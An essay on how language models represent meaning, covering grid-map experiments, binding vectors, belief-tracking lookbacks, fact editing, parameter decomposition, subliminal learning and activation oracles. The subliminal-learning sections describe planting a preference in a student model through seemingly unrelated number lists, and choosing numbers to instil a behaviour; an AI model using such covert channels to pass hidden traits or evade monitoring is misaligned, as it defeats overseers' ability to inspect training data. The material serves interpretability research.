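Unlike the letters in this task, ordinary words already have meanings. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, studied what happens to such words when a prompt gives them a new use. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid, then listed the words along a random walk from neighbour to neighbour. They gave the list to Llama 3.1 8B without training it further. To continue the list correctly, the model has to name a neighbour of the last word.

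The researchers averaged the activations for each word over the recent part of the list and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. As the list grew longer, these points gradually formed the shape of the grid. In a second experiment, the map was a ring with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. The activations for the two words were close together in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but nearly opposite each other by about layer 26.

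To measure the fit, they used a quantity called the *Dirichlet energy*,

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2$$

where $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours on the map and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. It fell as the list grew, and reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly.

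The old arrangement sometimes remains alongside the new one. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in a shuffled order, the ordinary weekly circle remained in the two main directions of variation, and the shuffled ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough examples, the model followed the shuffled order in its predictions. The activations for "Monday" therefore carried both sets of neighbours, much as the monkeys' brain activity carried both motion and colour. The prompt determined which set affected the answer.

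The researchers also moved a word on the map by changing its activations along two directions to match another word's. On the ring, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the new position 61 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent without the change. Using three directions raised the figure to 77 per cent. The map therefore affects the predictions but doesn't fully explain them.

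*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) describes further experiments with the same task. The arrangements formed again, but the models often could not use them flexibly. A position on the map may therefore mean "next to sand" when the model is continuing the list, but not when a computation needs the map for something else.

### Tags that tie a name to a country

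To solve the opening prompt, the network has to pair particular items and keep the pairs apart, and knowing which words are neighbours is not enough for that. Feng and Steinhardt studied this problem in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023). They used prompts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, followed by a question about which city one of them lives in.

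They proposed that the model adds matching tags to items that belong together. The activations for name $e$ and country $a$ in pair $k$ are then

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

The first term in each sum depends on what the item is, and the second, the *binding vector*, depends only on which pair the item belongs to. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose binding vector matches his, Thailand, and outputs "Bangkok". Smolensky's filler-role binding multiplies vectors because it represents a whole sentence as one pattern. Addition is enough here because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each word.

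If this is right, swapping the tags should swap the answers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over 500 samples, so that the particular names and countries cancelled out. They added this difference to the activations for the first country and subtracted it from those for the second. Before the swap, a 30-billion-weight version of LLaMA answered 99 per cent of questions about the first person correctly and 100 per cent of those about the second. After the swap, it answered 0 and 3 per cent correctly.

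The model consistently put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. If the activations had merely been damaged, it would have guessed and been right about half the time. Exchanging the tags on the names had the same effect. When the researchers exchanged both sets, the tags matched again and accuracy returned to at least 97 per cent. Random vectors of the same length made almost no difference.

The tags also worked outside the task they came from. When the researchers removed the tags from prompts with three people, accuracy fell to about 33 per cent, the level expected from guessing. Inserting tags from the original task brought accuracy to 88 per cent. Tags from questions about coloured shapes brought it to 71 per cent, but tags from a task with biographies brought it to only 47 per cent.

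### Which drink is in the cup

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced this kind of binding from the story to the answer. In one of their stories, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question is what one character believes a container holds, and the right answer is "unknown" if that character did not see it filled.

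In their account, which they tested mainly on Llama 3 70B, the model labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind, then uses the labels in what they call *lookbacks*. A lookback is like fetching a library book. One copy of the shelf mark is on the reader's slip (the *pointer*), another is on the shelf (the *address*), and the book is next to the second copy (the *payload*). When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model takes the following steps.

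1. During the story, the model stores three labels at the word "coffee": second character, second container and second drink.
2. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so the labels "second character" and "second container" reach the end of the prompt. Attention heads match them with the copies stored at "coffee" and retrieve the label "second drink".
3. Another lookback uses "second drink" to find the word "coffee" and bring it to the output.

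The account makes a surprising prediction about what the model holds at the end of the prompt between steps 2 and 3. Suppose a second story introduces Carla and her cup first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer to the same question is "tea", the first drink in that story. Researchers can copy the activations at the end of this second prompt into the model while it processes the first. The model's answer should then depend on what the copied activations mean.

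| Meaning of the copied activations | New answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant to the answer | coffee |
| "Tea" | tea |
| "The drink mentioned first" | beer |

When Prakash and colleagues copied the activations from any layer between 34 and 52, the answer consistently changed to "beer", which is wrong for both prompts. When they copied activations from layers after 56, the answer changed to "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories. The model therefore first identifies the drink by its place in the story, and represents the drink itself only a few layers later.

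Other stories state whether one character can observe the other. If Bob can see Carla, he should know what is in her cup. The researchers took a story in which he can't see her and copied in activations from one in which he can. In layers 10 to 23, copying only the activations for the sentence about what he sees changed the answer from "unknown". After layer 31, copying only those for the question and what follows it did the same. Copying both sets also worked in the layers between. The researchers infer that a further lookback connects the two parts of the prompt, but they are unsure exactly what it retrieves.

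### The first drink, whichever it is

Between layers 34 and 52, the same activations lead to "tea" in one story and "beer" in another. The drink they pick out depends on the context, but the rule for getting the drink from the context stays the same, as it does for the word "I" in Kaplan's account or a variable in algebra. A context-free label of "tea" or "beer" would therefore be wrong for one of the stories, while saying that the activations have no definite content would leave unexplained why the second story always leads to "beer".

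The evidence for a stable character is much better here than for the factuality direction that Lampinen and colleagues studied. The rule predicted an answer that neither prompt would have produced alone, and the prediction held with different story characters, containers and drinks. To apply the rule, we only need to know the order of the drinks, not the rest of the network's state. Later layers also use the activations in the way the rule describes, so this isn't just a pattern that an observer can decode. The activations can also misrepresent, because after the swap they pick out the beer even though the question is about Carla's cup.

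The exact rule is less certain. In these stories, the first drink mentioned always belongs to the first character, so a rule based on "the first character's drink" would give the same answers. A story that introduced Bob before Carla but mentioned her coffee before his beer could distinguish the two rules. Feng and Steinhardt have some evidence on a similar question. One of their tasks lists all the names before any of the countries, and tags from that task still gave 87 per cent accuracy in the ordinary prompts, so those tags can't depend on a name and its country being next to each other in the text.

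### Larger models, other tasks and longer lists

Both mechanisms appear in more than one model. Feng and Steinhardt found binding vectors in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, Pythia and LLaMA, and exchanging the tags worked more reliably in larger models. They also found a question-answering task in which the model paired items by a different method. Prakash and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their swaps on Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 14B. In Qwen, the mechanism also handled stories with three characters who can't see one another. When the three-character stories said who could see whom, none of the three models answered reliably.

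The researchers chose these models because they could do the original task. Llama 3 8B, by contrast, answered only 35 per cent of the questions correctly, even when the stories did not mention who could see whom. The swaps also used only stories whose questions the model had answered correctly. The results therefore show how a model tracks beliefs when it succeeds, but little about what happens when it fails.

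The internal pattern that carries a meaning can change from one kind of text to another even if the rule does not. Prakash and colleagues found signs of the same lookbacks in BigToM, an existing collection of more varied stories about beliefs. The pointer to the answer appeared in similar layers, but in significantly different directions within the activations. Someone who had learned to read "the first drink" from the simple stories therefore could not rely on the same directions to read the equivalent pointer in BigToM. The binding vectors, by contrast, worked across several tasks.

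The most serious qualification concerns longer lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion weights. They suspected that the models used more than a pointer to a place in the list, and designed swaps to separate it from two alternatives. In their example, the first prompt lists what four people love: Ann ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and asks about Tim. The second lists Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks about Ann. The researchers copied the activations at the end of the second prompt into the first.

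| Mechanism | Meaning of the copied activations | New answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "The item in the second pair" | jam |
| Lexical | "Whatever goes with Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | "The word 'pie' in this text" | pie |

The models used all three mechanisms. In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20 per cent of Gemma 2 2B's answers. Many of the answers that no mechanism predicted exactly were close to the position indicated by the positional mechanism. A formula that combined a blurred position with the other two mechanisms matched that model's answer probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that used only an exact position scored 0.44, which is worse than treating every answer as equally likely.

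This is compatible with the "beer" result, because each drink in a two-drink story is first or last in the list. The lexical mechanism also has a stable character, "whatever goes with Ann", which picks out pie in one prompt and ale in the other.

To test whether the reflexive mechanism is an ordinary representation of the answer, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the answer to the second prompt to "cod", a word that the first prompt does not contain. The copied activations did not make the model answer "cod", although activations from one layer later did. So at the earlier layer, the activations refer to a word in the text, and without that word they pick out nothing, like the phrase "that glass" when there is no glass on the table.

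In ordinary use, the three mechanisms point to the same item, and together they give a definite answer even if none of them would alone. In the middle of a long list, the positional mechanism alone is less precise, and its meaning is closer to "somewhere around the tenth group" than to "the tenth group". When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became even less precise. With about 10,000 words or word pieces of filler, the positional information for the first half of the list had almost disappeared, except for the first group.

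## What a network's weights can be said to store

When a prompt about Alice and Bob ends, the activations that tied Bob to Thailand are gone. The model can still name Bangkok as the capital of Thailand in response to the next prompt. That ability must come from the weights, but it doesn't follow that some part of the weights means that Bangkok is the capital.

### Sixteen propositions in 73 numbers

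Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that in some networks no part has a meaning of this kind. They trained a small network, Network A, to judge sixteen propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). They encoded each proposition as sixteen binary digits, eight for the animal (11000011 for dogs) and eight for what it has (00001111 for fur). The network had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit, with 68 weights and five biases (trained numbers that raise or lower a unit's activation). They trained it until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

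People ordinarily assume that they can gain, lose and use beliefs one at a time. Henry, for example, may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau may believe that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service, and either belief could lead him to infer that the butler is lying. There is normally a fact about which one he used. Ramsey and colleagues found nothing like this in Network A, where each answer depends on many weights that also contribute to many other answers. An input of 0 contributes nothing through its four weights, so "Dogs have fur" uses only half of the weights from the input units, but every other proposition about dogs uses some of the same ones. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one proposition caused a particular answer.

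Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B in the same way on the same propositions and one more, "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the new proposition. Both networks have the information that dogs have fur, but the researchers saw nothing in their units and weights that would identify them as systems with the same belief. They argued that if human memory works like this, beliefs as we ordinarily think of them don't exist.

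The comparison between the two networks is weaker than it looks. Training usually starts from random weights, and two networks that start from different weights will end up with different weights even if they learn the same propositions. Many of the differences between A and B may therefore come from their starting weights rather than from what they learned about fish.

### Clusters and dispositions

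Clark had considered networks like these in *Connectionist Minds* (1990), several years before *Twisted Tales*. He replied that distinct states can appear at a higher level of description than units and weights. One example is NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce written English. When its designers, Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg, grouped its hidden activations by similarity, the vowels separated from the consonants. Networks that started from different random weights produced much the same groups. Two networks can therefore have similarities that aren't apparent from a list of their weights.

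These groups consist of activation patterns, however, and Ramsey and colleagues argued that beliefs can't be such patterns. A pattern exists only while the network is processing the relevant input, whereas most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it. One could instead identify the belief with the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that such dispositions can't act separately, so we can't say that the disposition concerning the hotel helped produce an answer while the one concerning the train played no part.

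In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey argued that a mere disposition to respond is not a representation. A sugar cube has a lasting disposition to dissolve in water, but nobody thinks it represents water. On this view, saying that a network's weights tacitly represent that dogs have fur adds nothing to saying that the weights make the network answer correctly.

This seems right about the weights as a whole, but the case would change if researchers found smaller parts that made a separate difference. Ramsey and colleagues conceded in 1990 that a hidden system of separate encodings would seriously undermine their argument, though they thought it was up to critics to show that one was likely. Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, thinks beliefs could survive even if connectionism doesn't vindicate them, since quantum physics doesn't vindicate our everyday notion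 of tables and chairs, yet tables and chairs still exist.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues seemed to have found something close to separate encodings. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, they added noise to the name of a subject, such as "the Eiffel Tower", so that a language model no longer gave the correct answer. They then restored the model's original activations in one place at a time to see where this brought the answer back. Restoring activations in the middle layers at the end of the name had a large effect, so they looked there for weights to edit.

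Let $k$ be the activation vector that enters one weight matrix $W$ at the end of "the Eiffel Tower", and let $v$ be an output vector that would lead the model to say "Rome". The edit replaces $W$ with

$$W' = W + (v - Wk)\,u^{\top}, \qquad u \cdot k = 1$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ now gives $v$. Inputs at right angles to $u$ give the same result as before, and Meng and colleagues chose $u$ to disturb typical inputs as little as possible. The edited model placed the tower in Rome even when they reworded the prompt. An edit like this can alter every number in the matrix and change the answer about one subject while leaving answers about others largely intact, so an engineer can change a fact separately even if it has no weights of its own.

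Peter Hase and colleagues showed in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that a successful edit to a layer is poor evidence that the model had stored the fact there. Causal tracing, which restores activations to see which ones recover the fact, barely predicted which layers were good places to edit, and edits often worked in layers where restoring activations had done little. An edit in one layer can change a fact stored elsewhere, just as an erratum slip at the front of a book can correct a mistake on page 90.

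Later critics doubt that the edits change what they are supposed to change. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) calls the success of editing illusory, and *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) questions the usual tests of locality, the requirement that an edit leave other knowledge unchanged. An edit could pass a weak test by simply making "Rome" more likely after any mention of the Eiffel Tower. The model would then give the desired answer when asked where the tower is, but it might also complete "The Eiffel Tower is not in" with "Rome". Such an edit has a definite effect, but we shouldn't describe its content as the proposition that the tower is in Rome.

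### Splitting weights into pieces

*Parameter decomposition* tries to split a network's existing weights, whereas editing adds something to them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) explains that this is difficult because the weights form one long list of numbers with no obvious division into parts. It proposes looking for pieces that add up to the whole list, only a few of which matter for any one input.

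A matrix of four weights is enough to show why this bears on Network A:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\4&-2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\3&-3\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the input is always either $(1,1)$, for dogs, or $(1,-1)$, for fish. The first piece gives $(4,2)$ for dogs and $(0,0)$ for fish. The second gives $(0,0)$ for dogs and $(2,6)$ for fish. All four weights contribute to both answers. Deleting the second piece changes all four weights, but it removes only the answer about fish and leaves the answer about dogs unchanged. Henry could lose his belief about the car keys in this way even if every connection in his memory also served his other beliefs.

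The right split depends on the inputs. If dogs were $(1,0)$ and fish were $(0,1)$, the useful pieces of the same matrix would be its two columns. Someone with only the four numbers couldn't tell which split to use.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) developed the first of the recent methods in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They explain that standard ways of factoring a matrix can't identify mechanisms in superposition, and that they work on one layer at a time, although a mechanism may span several. Their own method uses a lot of memory, because each piece is as long as the network's full list of weights. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduces the memory needed by splitting each matrix into *rank-one* pieces. Like the two pieces above, each rank-one piece responds to a single direction in its input and produces output along a single direction.

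*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) lists the requirements for successfully splitting a network's weights into pieces. The pieces must add up to the original weights, each must be as simple as possible, and each input should activate as few as possible. Removing any combination of the inactive pieces must not change the output. This last requirement is the most relevant to Clouseau, because it gives a definite meaning to the claim that one part of memory was inactive while another was in use. A second network learns which pieces matter for which inputs.

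Researchers had scaled the approach up to a language model with 28 million weights, not counting the tables that turn words into vectors. Llama 3.1 8B has nearly 300 times as many. *Targeted Recovery* saves computation by looking only for the pieces that process a chosen set of texts.

Even a perfect split might not yield one piece for each belief. Network A correctly classified "cats have legs" as true and "cats have scales" as false, although neither proposition was in its training set. It must have used what cats and dogs have in common, so splitting its weights would more likely yield pieces that several propositions share. Parts of the weights could then be separately active, which Ramsey and colleagues deny, but they would still be right that no part is the belief that dogs have fur.

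### Lists of numbers that carry a preference

*Subliminal Learning* (Alex Cloud and colleagues, July 2025) describes a stranger way to put something into weights. A *teacher* model with a certain trait produced data that seemed unrelated to the trait, and a *student* model trained on that data acquired the trait.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for animal preferences. The researchers instruct a teacher model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. The teacher then continues lists such as "378, 232, 489, 550", and the researchers discard replies that contain anything except three-digit numbers and separators. They train the student, a copy of the original model without the instruction, on 10,000 of these lists, then ask it fifty questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", a hundred times each. In one version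 with wolves, Qwen2.5 7B mentioned a wolf in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training and 50.4 per cent afterwards.

In the original experiments, lists from a teacher without the preference did not give it to the student. Shuffling the numbers across the teacher's replies, which kept the numbers but destroyed their order, also greatly weakened the transfer in GPT-4.1 nano. When the teacher and student came from different model families, the preference generally failed to transfer. The lists therefore seemed to carry information that only a model closely related to the teacher could pick up.

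### Why the starting weights matter

A network with two weights shows how this can happen. Let its liking for owls be $w_1$ and the number it writes be $w_1 + w_2$. Teacher and student both start with weights $(0, 0)$. Giving the teacher a liking for owls moves its weights to $(1, 0)$, so it now writes 1. The student then trains to write 1. Both weights affect the number equally, so training raises them equally, to $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. The student has acquired half of the teacher's liking for owls from the number alone.

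A student that starts at $(0, 2)$ outputs 2, so training it to output 1 lowers both weights by a half, to $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac32)$. Training on the same number from the same teacher has therefore given this student a dislike of owls.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general result for a student that starts from the teacher's original weights. Suppose the teacher's weights have changed by a small amount $d$, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the network's outputs on the training inputs respond to small changes in its weights. The argument below is for a student that trains to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's.

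1. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $Jd$.
2. One small training step changes the student's weights by about $\eta J^{\top}Jd$, where $\eta$ is a positive number that sets the size of the step.
3. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

$$d \cdot (\eta J^{\top}Jd) = \eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

So the student's step never moves it against the teacher's change, whatever the training inputs are about. If the teacher acquired its trait through one small step of training, the student's step also moves it towards the trait, or at worst has no immediate effect on the trait. If the student and teacher start from different weights, the difference in their outputs is no longer $Jd$, and the guarantee no longer holds.

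The theorem covers only one step, and real training takes thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the overlap lasts. Their teacher learned to classify handwritten digits with ten of its thirteen outputs. The student had the same starting weights and trained only to match the other three outputs, on images of random noise. It still classified 55.28 per cent of test digits correctly on average, where guessing would give about 10 per cent. The overlap between the two directions was positive on about 78 per cent of steps but tiny, with the directions on average less than half a degree from perpendicular.

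When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part from each step, the student's accuracy fell to 10.14 per cent, although it still learned to match the three outputs just as well. This is strong evidence that the overlap transfers the ability. Li, Ying and colleagues call a shared starting point a strict prerequisite in experiments of this kind (*Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, 2026), but results from language models have been less clear-cut.

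### How exclusive the code is

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found in two language models that instructing the teacher to love cats has much the same effect as adding a fixed vector to its activations. Training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in a similar direction. When they added the student's shift to the original model, it favoured cats without any training, and when they removed the shift from the student, more than half of the effect disappeared. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that when a vector was added directly to the teacher, part of it reappeared in the student at the same layers.

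This suggests why transfer between model families is weak. The vector for cats has side effects on the numbers a model writes, and these depend on how that model arranges its activations. A student with the same arrangement can best reproduce the side effects by learning the same vector, but the cat vector of a student with a different arrangement would produce different numbers.

Nief and colleagues found that a student's learned preference can also depend on the instruction in its prompt. They trained most of their students with *LoRA*, a method that freezes the original weights and adds a small correction to each matrix. In one experiment, the wolf lists came with a standing instruction that began "You are ChatGPT". Under the same instruction, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers. With the same weights but an instruction that began "You are Qwen", it mentioned them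 in 0.9 per cent. The correction is therefore better described as "prefer wolves when the prompt names ChatGPT" than as "prefer wolves".

In Qwen, the effect vanished when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights directly, so they called it an artifact of LoRA. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) showed that this is not true in general by producing the effect without LoRA in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. Tang and colleagues also varied what the teacher and student had in common. In the table, a run succeeds if the student gives the target animal a higher probability than any control student does.

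| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training texts in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row is well above chance, so the effect doesn't require shared starting weights. But sharing them makes a large difference, and so does later training, since models with the same starting weights can diverge enough to lose most of the effect. The cross-model figures may also overstate the effect, because Tang and colleagues often needed long training to get their strongest results in Pythia, and this damaged the student's general command of language.

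The frequencies of the numbers alone carry some of the signal, which makes it cruder than the shuffling result suggested. Tang and colleagues made artificial lists by drawing numbers at random, taking only the frequencies from the teacher. These lists kept between 40 and 92 per cent of the transfer between copies of the same model in Pythia, and between 5 and 36 per cent in OLMo. So even the feature of the lists that carries the preference differs between models.

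Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used lists of purely random numbers and no teacher model. They calculated how much training on each number would push a small Llama model towards or away from naming the elephant as its favourite animal. They then trained a fresh copy to predict the same lists, but excluded from its training target the 27 per cent of numbers that pushed hardest against elephants. The copy's rate of choosing elephants rose from 17 to 80 per cent. Excluding numbers chosen at random made almost no difference.

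The numbers that worked best varied between models, even those trained by the same recipe from different random seeds. Long and Paulo had made their calculation on a copy already trained on the random lists. When they used the untrained model instead, the elephant rate reached only about 28 per cent. Researchers can thus work out in advance which numbers count in favour of elephants for a particular model at a particular stage of its training, but no table of numbers and animals would hold for models in general.

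### What a change in weights can mean

A single weight rarely stores anything worth reporting. In the small matrix for dogs and fish, the weight of 3 is the sum of a 2 that matters for dogs and a 1 that matters for fish, and it would divide differently with other inputs. We can more plausibly say that a piece of the matrix stores something, because it has a definite function once we know the range of inputs and what the rest of the network does with the result. We can test a claim about that function by deleting the piece.

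The meaning of a change in weights also depends on the particular network it is applied to. Network A's four hidden units can exchange places, along with their weights and biases, in 24 ways, and all 24 arrangements give identical answers. Suppose we train Network A further until it accepts "Fish have eggs", and write down the 73 changes. These changes make the network accept the new proposition when we add them to the original weights. If we add them to one of the other arrangements instead, they fall on the wrong units, and there is no reason to expect the network to learn anything about fish. Similarly, a publisher's list of corrections by page and line is useful for only one edition of a book, and Adrian Thompson's evolved configuration worked properly only on the silicon where it had evolved.

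William Ramsey would point out that a change to the weights can have a definite effect without having a definite content. Training supplies part of what is missing by setting a standard of correctness. We kept the 73 changes because they made the network answer correctly about fish and eggs, so if it later rejects the proposition, it has made an error by that standard.

By that standard, the wolf-loving student is an awkward case. Its training rewarded it only for predicting numbers, and it acquired the preference because the two were linked in the weights, as blue eyes were linked to a thick coat in Wheeler's imaginary animal. If the gene for blue eyes codes for nothing, then the new weights don't code for the student's liking for wolves, however reliably they produce it. Long and Paulo also rewarded their student only for predicting numbers, but they chose those numbers for their expected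 effect on its answers about elephants.

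## How much of a reading comes from the reader

Researchers can interpret weights or activations only through a reader, such as a probe, an autoencoder or another language model. If the reader has enough information or capacity of its own, the meaning they find may come from the reader.

Clark's reply to the myth of the self-contained code carries the same risk, because he lets a code's surroundings supply whatever the code leaves out, without limiting how much. The machine that prints *War and Peace* when it reads a single 1, for example, supplies the whole novel. Anyone free to choose the surroundings could therefore credit any state with any meaning.

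### Stones that run programs

Philosophers had met this problem in debates about whether the mind is a kind of computer program. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object runs every simple program. A stone warming in the sun, for example, is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Suppose its states at four successive seconds are $s_1$, $s_2$, $s_3$ and $s_4$. A program for a traffic light alternates between red and green. If "red" means "$s_1$ or $s_3$" and "green" means "$s_2$ or $s_4$", the stone goes through the program's states in the right order. John Searle similarly wrote that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules must have the program's structure.

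We can write the stone's mapping only after we know what the stone did, and we can't use it to work out what would have happened if a pedestrian had pressed the button. David Chalmers and others therefore replied that an object runs a program only if it would also have gone through the right states in other circumstances. This condition excludes the stone. But Putnam also argued that an object with the right inputs and outputs would count as running every program that turns those inputs into those outputs, whatever goes on inside it.

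### Language models that put activations into words

The readers that researchers now use on neural networks know far more than a list of stone states. *Patchscopes* (2024) describes a way for one language model to describe the activations of another, or of a copy of itself:

1. Run the target model on some text and record its activation at one word and one layer.
2. Give the describing model a different prompt, such as "The name of the city is", and put the recorded activation in place of one of its own.
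3. Let the describing model continue, and treat the continuation as a description of the activation.

If the two models are the same, this needs no training. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained the describing model instead. Their oracle's prompt contains a few question marks as placeholders, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, they add a recorded activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$, scaled to the same length:

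$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The oracles learned from about a million examples to answer questions about a model's instructions, classify texts and predict the words just before or after the recorded ones. They could then answer questions unlike those in training. In one test, copies of Gemma 2 9B had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. An oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that looked inside the model.

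### What the describing model could have known anyway

A description of an activation can be correct even if the activation contributed nothing to it. The describing model may have reconstructed the input text and answered from that, or used its own knowledge of the world. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested both possibilities using Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), a trained method from which activation oracles developed.

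The researchers first used questions from earlier evaluations of such methods, for example about a country's currency or an athlete's sport. For comparison, they gave the describing model the original text and the question, without the activations. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 38 | 64 |
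| Ministral 8B | 61 | 27 | 68 |

LIT's score of 64 per cent is no evidence that it read facts about currencies from Llama's activations, because Llama does just as well without the activations.

Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations in layer 15. An ordinary copy of Llama then answered the same questions from the reconstructed text alone. It was right 64 per cent of the time on average, compared with 61 per cent for LIT with activations from that layer. A model that describes activations could therefore do well by recovering the input text and answering from it.

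To separate the two models' knowledge, they wrote biographies of imaginary people, each with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes. They trained only the target model on the biographies, then asked for attributes that the prompt did not mention. In the first version of the biographies, the attributes fitted stereotypes about the people's names, and LIT gave the right country 72 per cent of the time. In the second, the researchers shuffled the attributes, and its score fell to 3 per cent. In the third, the names and attributes were entirely made up, and both methods scored zero on every attribute.

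With the shuffled biographies, the describing model's answers matched the original, stereotyped versions better than the ones the target had learned, because the answers came mostly from the names.

Li and colleagues also reversed the arrangement, giving the describing model information about the invented people that the target lacked. Depending on the attribute, LIT was right 12 to 45 per cent of the time and Patchscopes 24 to 50 per cent. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of the correct answers could have been lucky guesses. But even those guesses could not have come from the target, because it had never been exposed to the invented foods and countries.

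Despite these failures, describing models do sometimes report information from the target. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their own biographies. Their oracles for openly available models named about 14 per cent of the attributes, compared with about 5 per cent for describing models without the training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. Knowing stereotypes doesn't help with shuffled attributes, so some of these answers must have come from the activations. Some of the answers about the secret words must have come from the activations too.

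The openly available target models could answer more than 80 per cent of the open-ended questions, so the oracles missed most of the information those models had. Karvonen and colleagues also found that the oracles often produced wrong guesses with no indication of uncertainty. A user who gets a single answer can't tell whether it came from the target's activations or from the oracle.

Later work has not removed the difficulty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes better training conversations and using activations from several layers at once, but acknowledges that an oracle can still score as well as a perfect one on many tests by reconstructing the text. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) make the reconstruction an explicit step. One model turns an activation into text, and a separate model answers questions from that text. This recovered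 the gist of the source text up to 17.1 percentage points more often than the best rival method. Users can also read the intermediate text to see what an answer depends on. But the method aims to recover what the target model read, so if the target drew a conclusion that isn't in the text, the second model has to draw it again by itself.

### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

A *natural language autoencoder* checks its descriptions against the activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, made one from two modified copies of the target model. The first copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. The second, the reconstructor, gets only the English and tries to produce the original activation. Training rewards the pair for making the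 reconstruction $\hat{h}$ close to the original $h$. The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. For three Claude models, the final scores were between 0.6 and 0.8.

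This improves on an oracle that nobody checks, because the verbalizer loses some reward when its guess misleads the reconstructor. But Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a description can contain enough to identify an activation without being true of it. The verbalizer could write about cheese whenever the activation concerned French law, and a reconstructor that had learned this pairing would produce the right activation. The reconstructor would supply the link between "cheese" and French law, as a codebook does for a ship's codeword.

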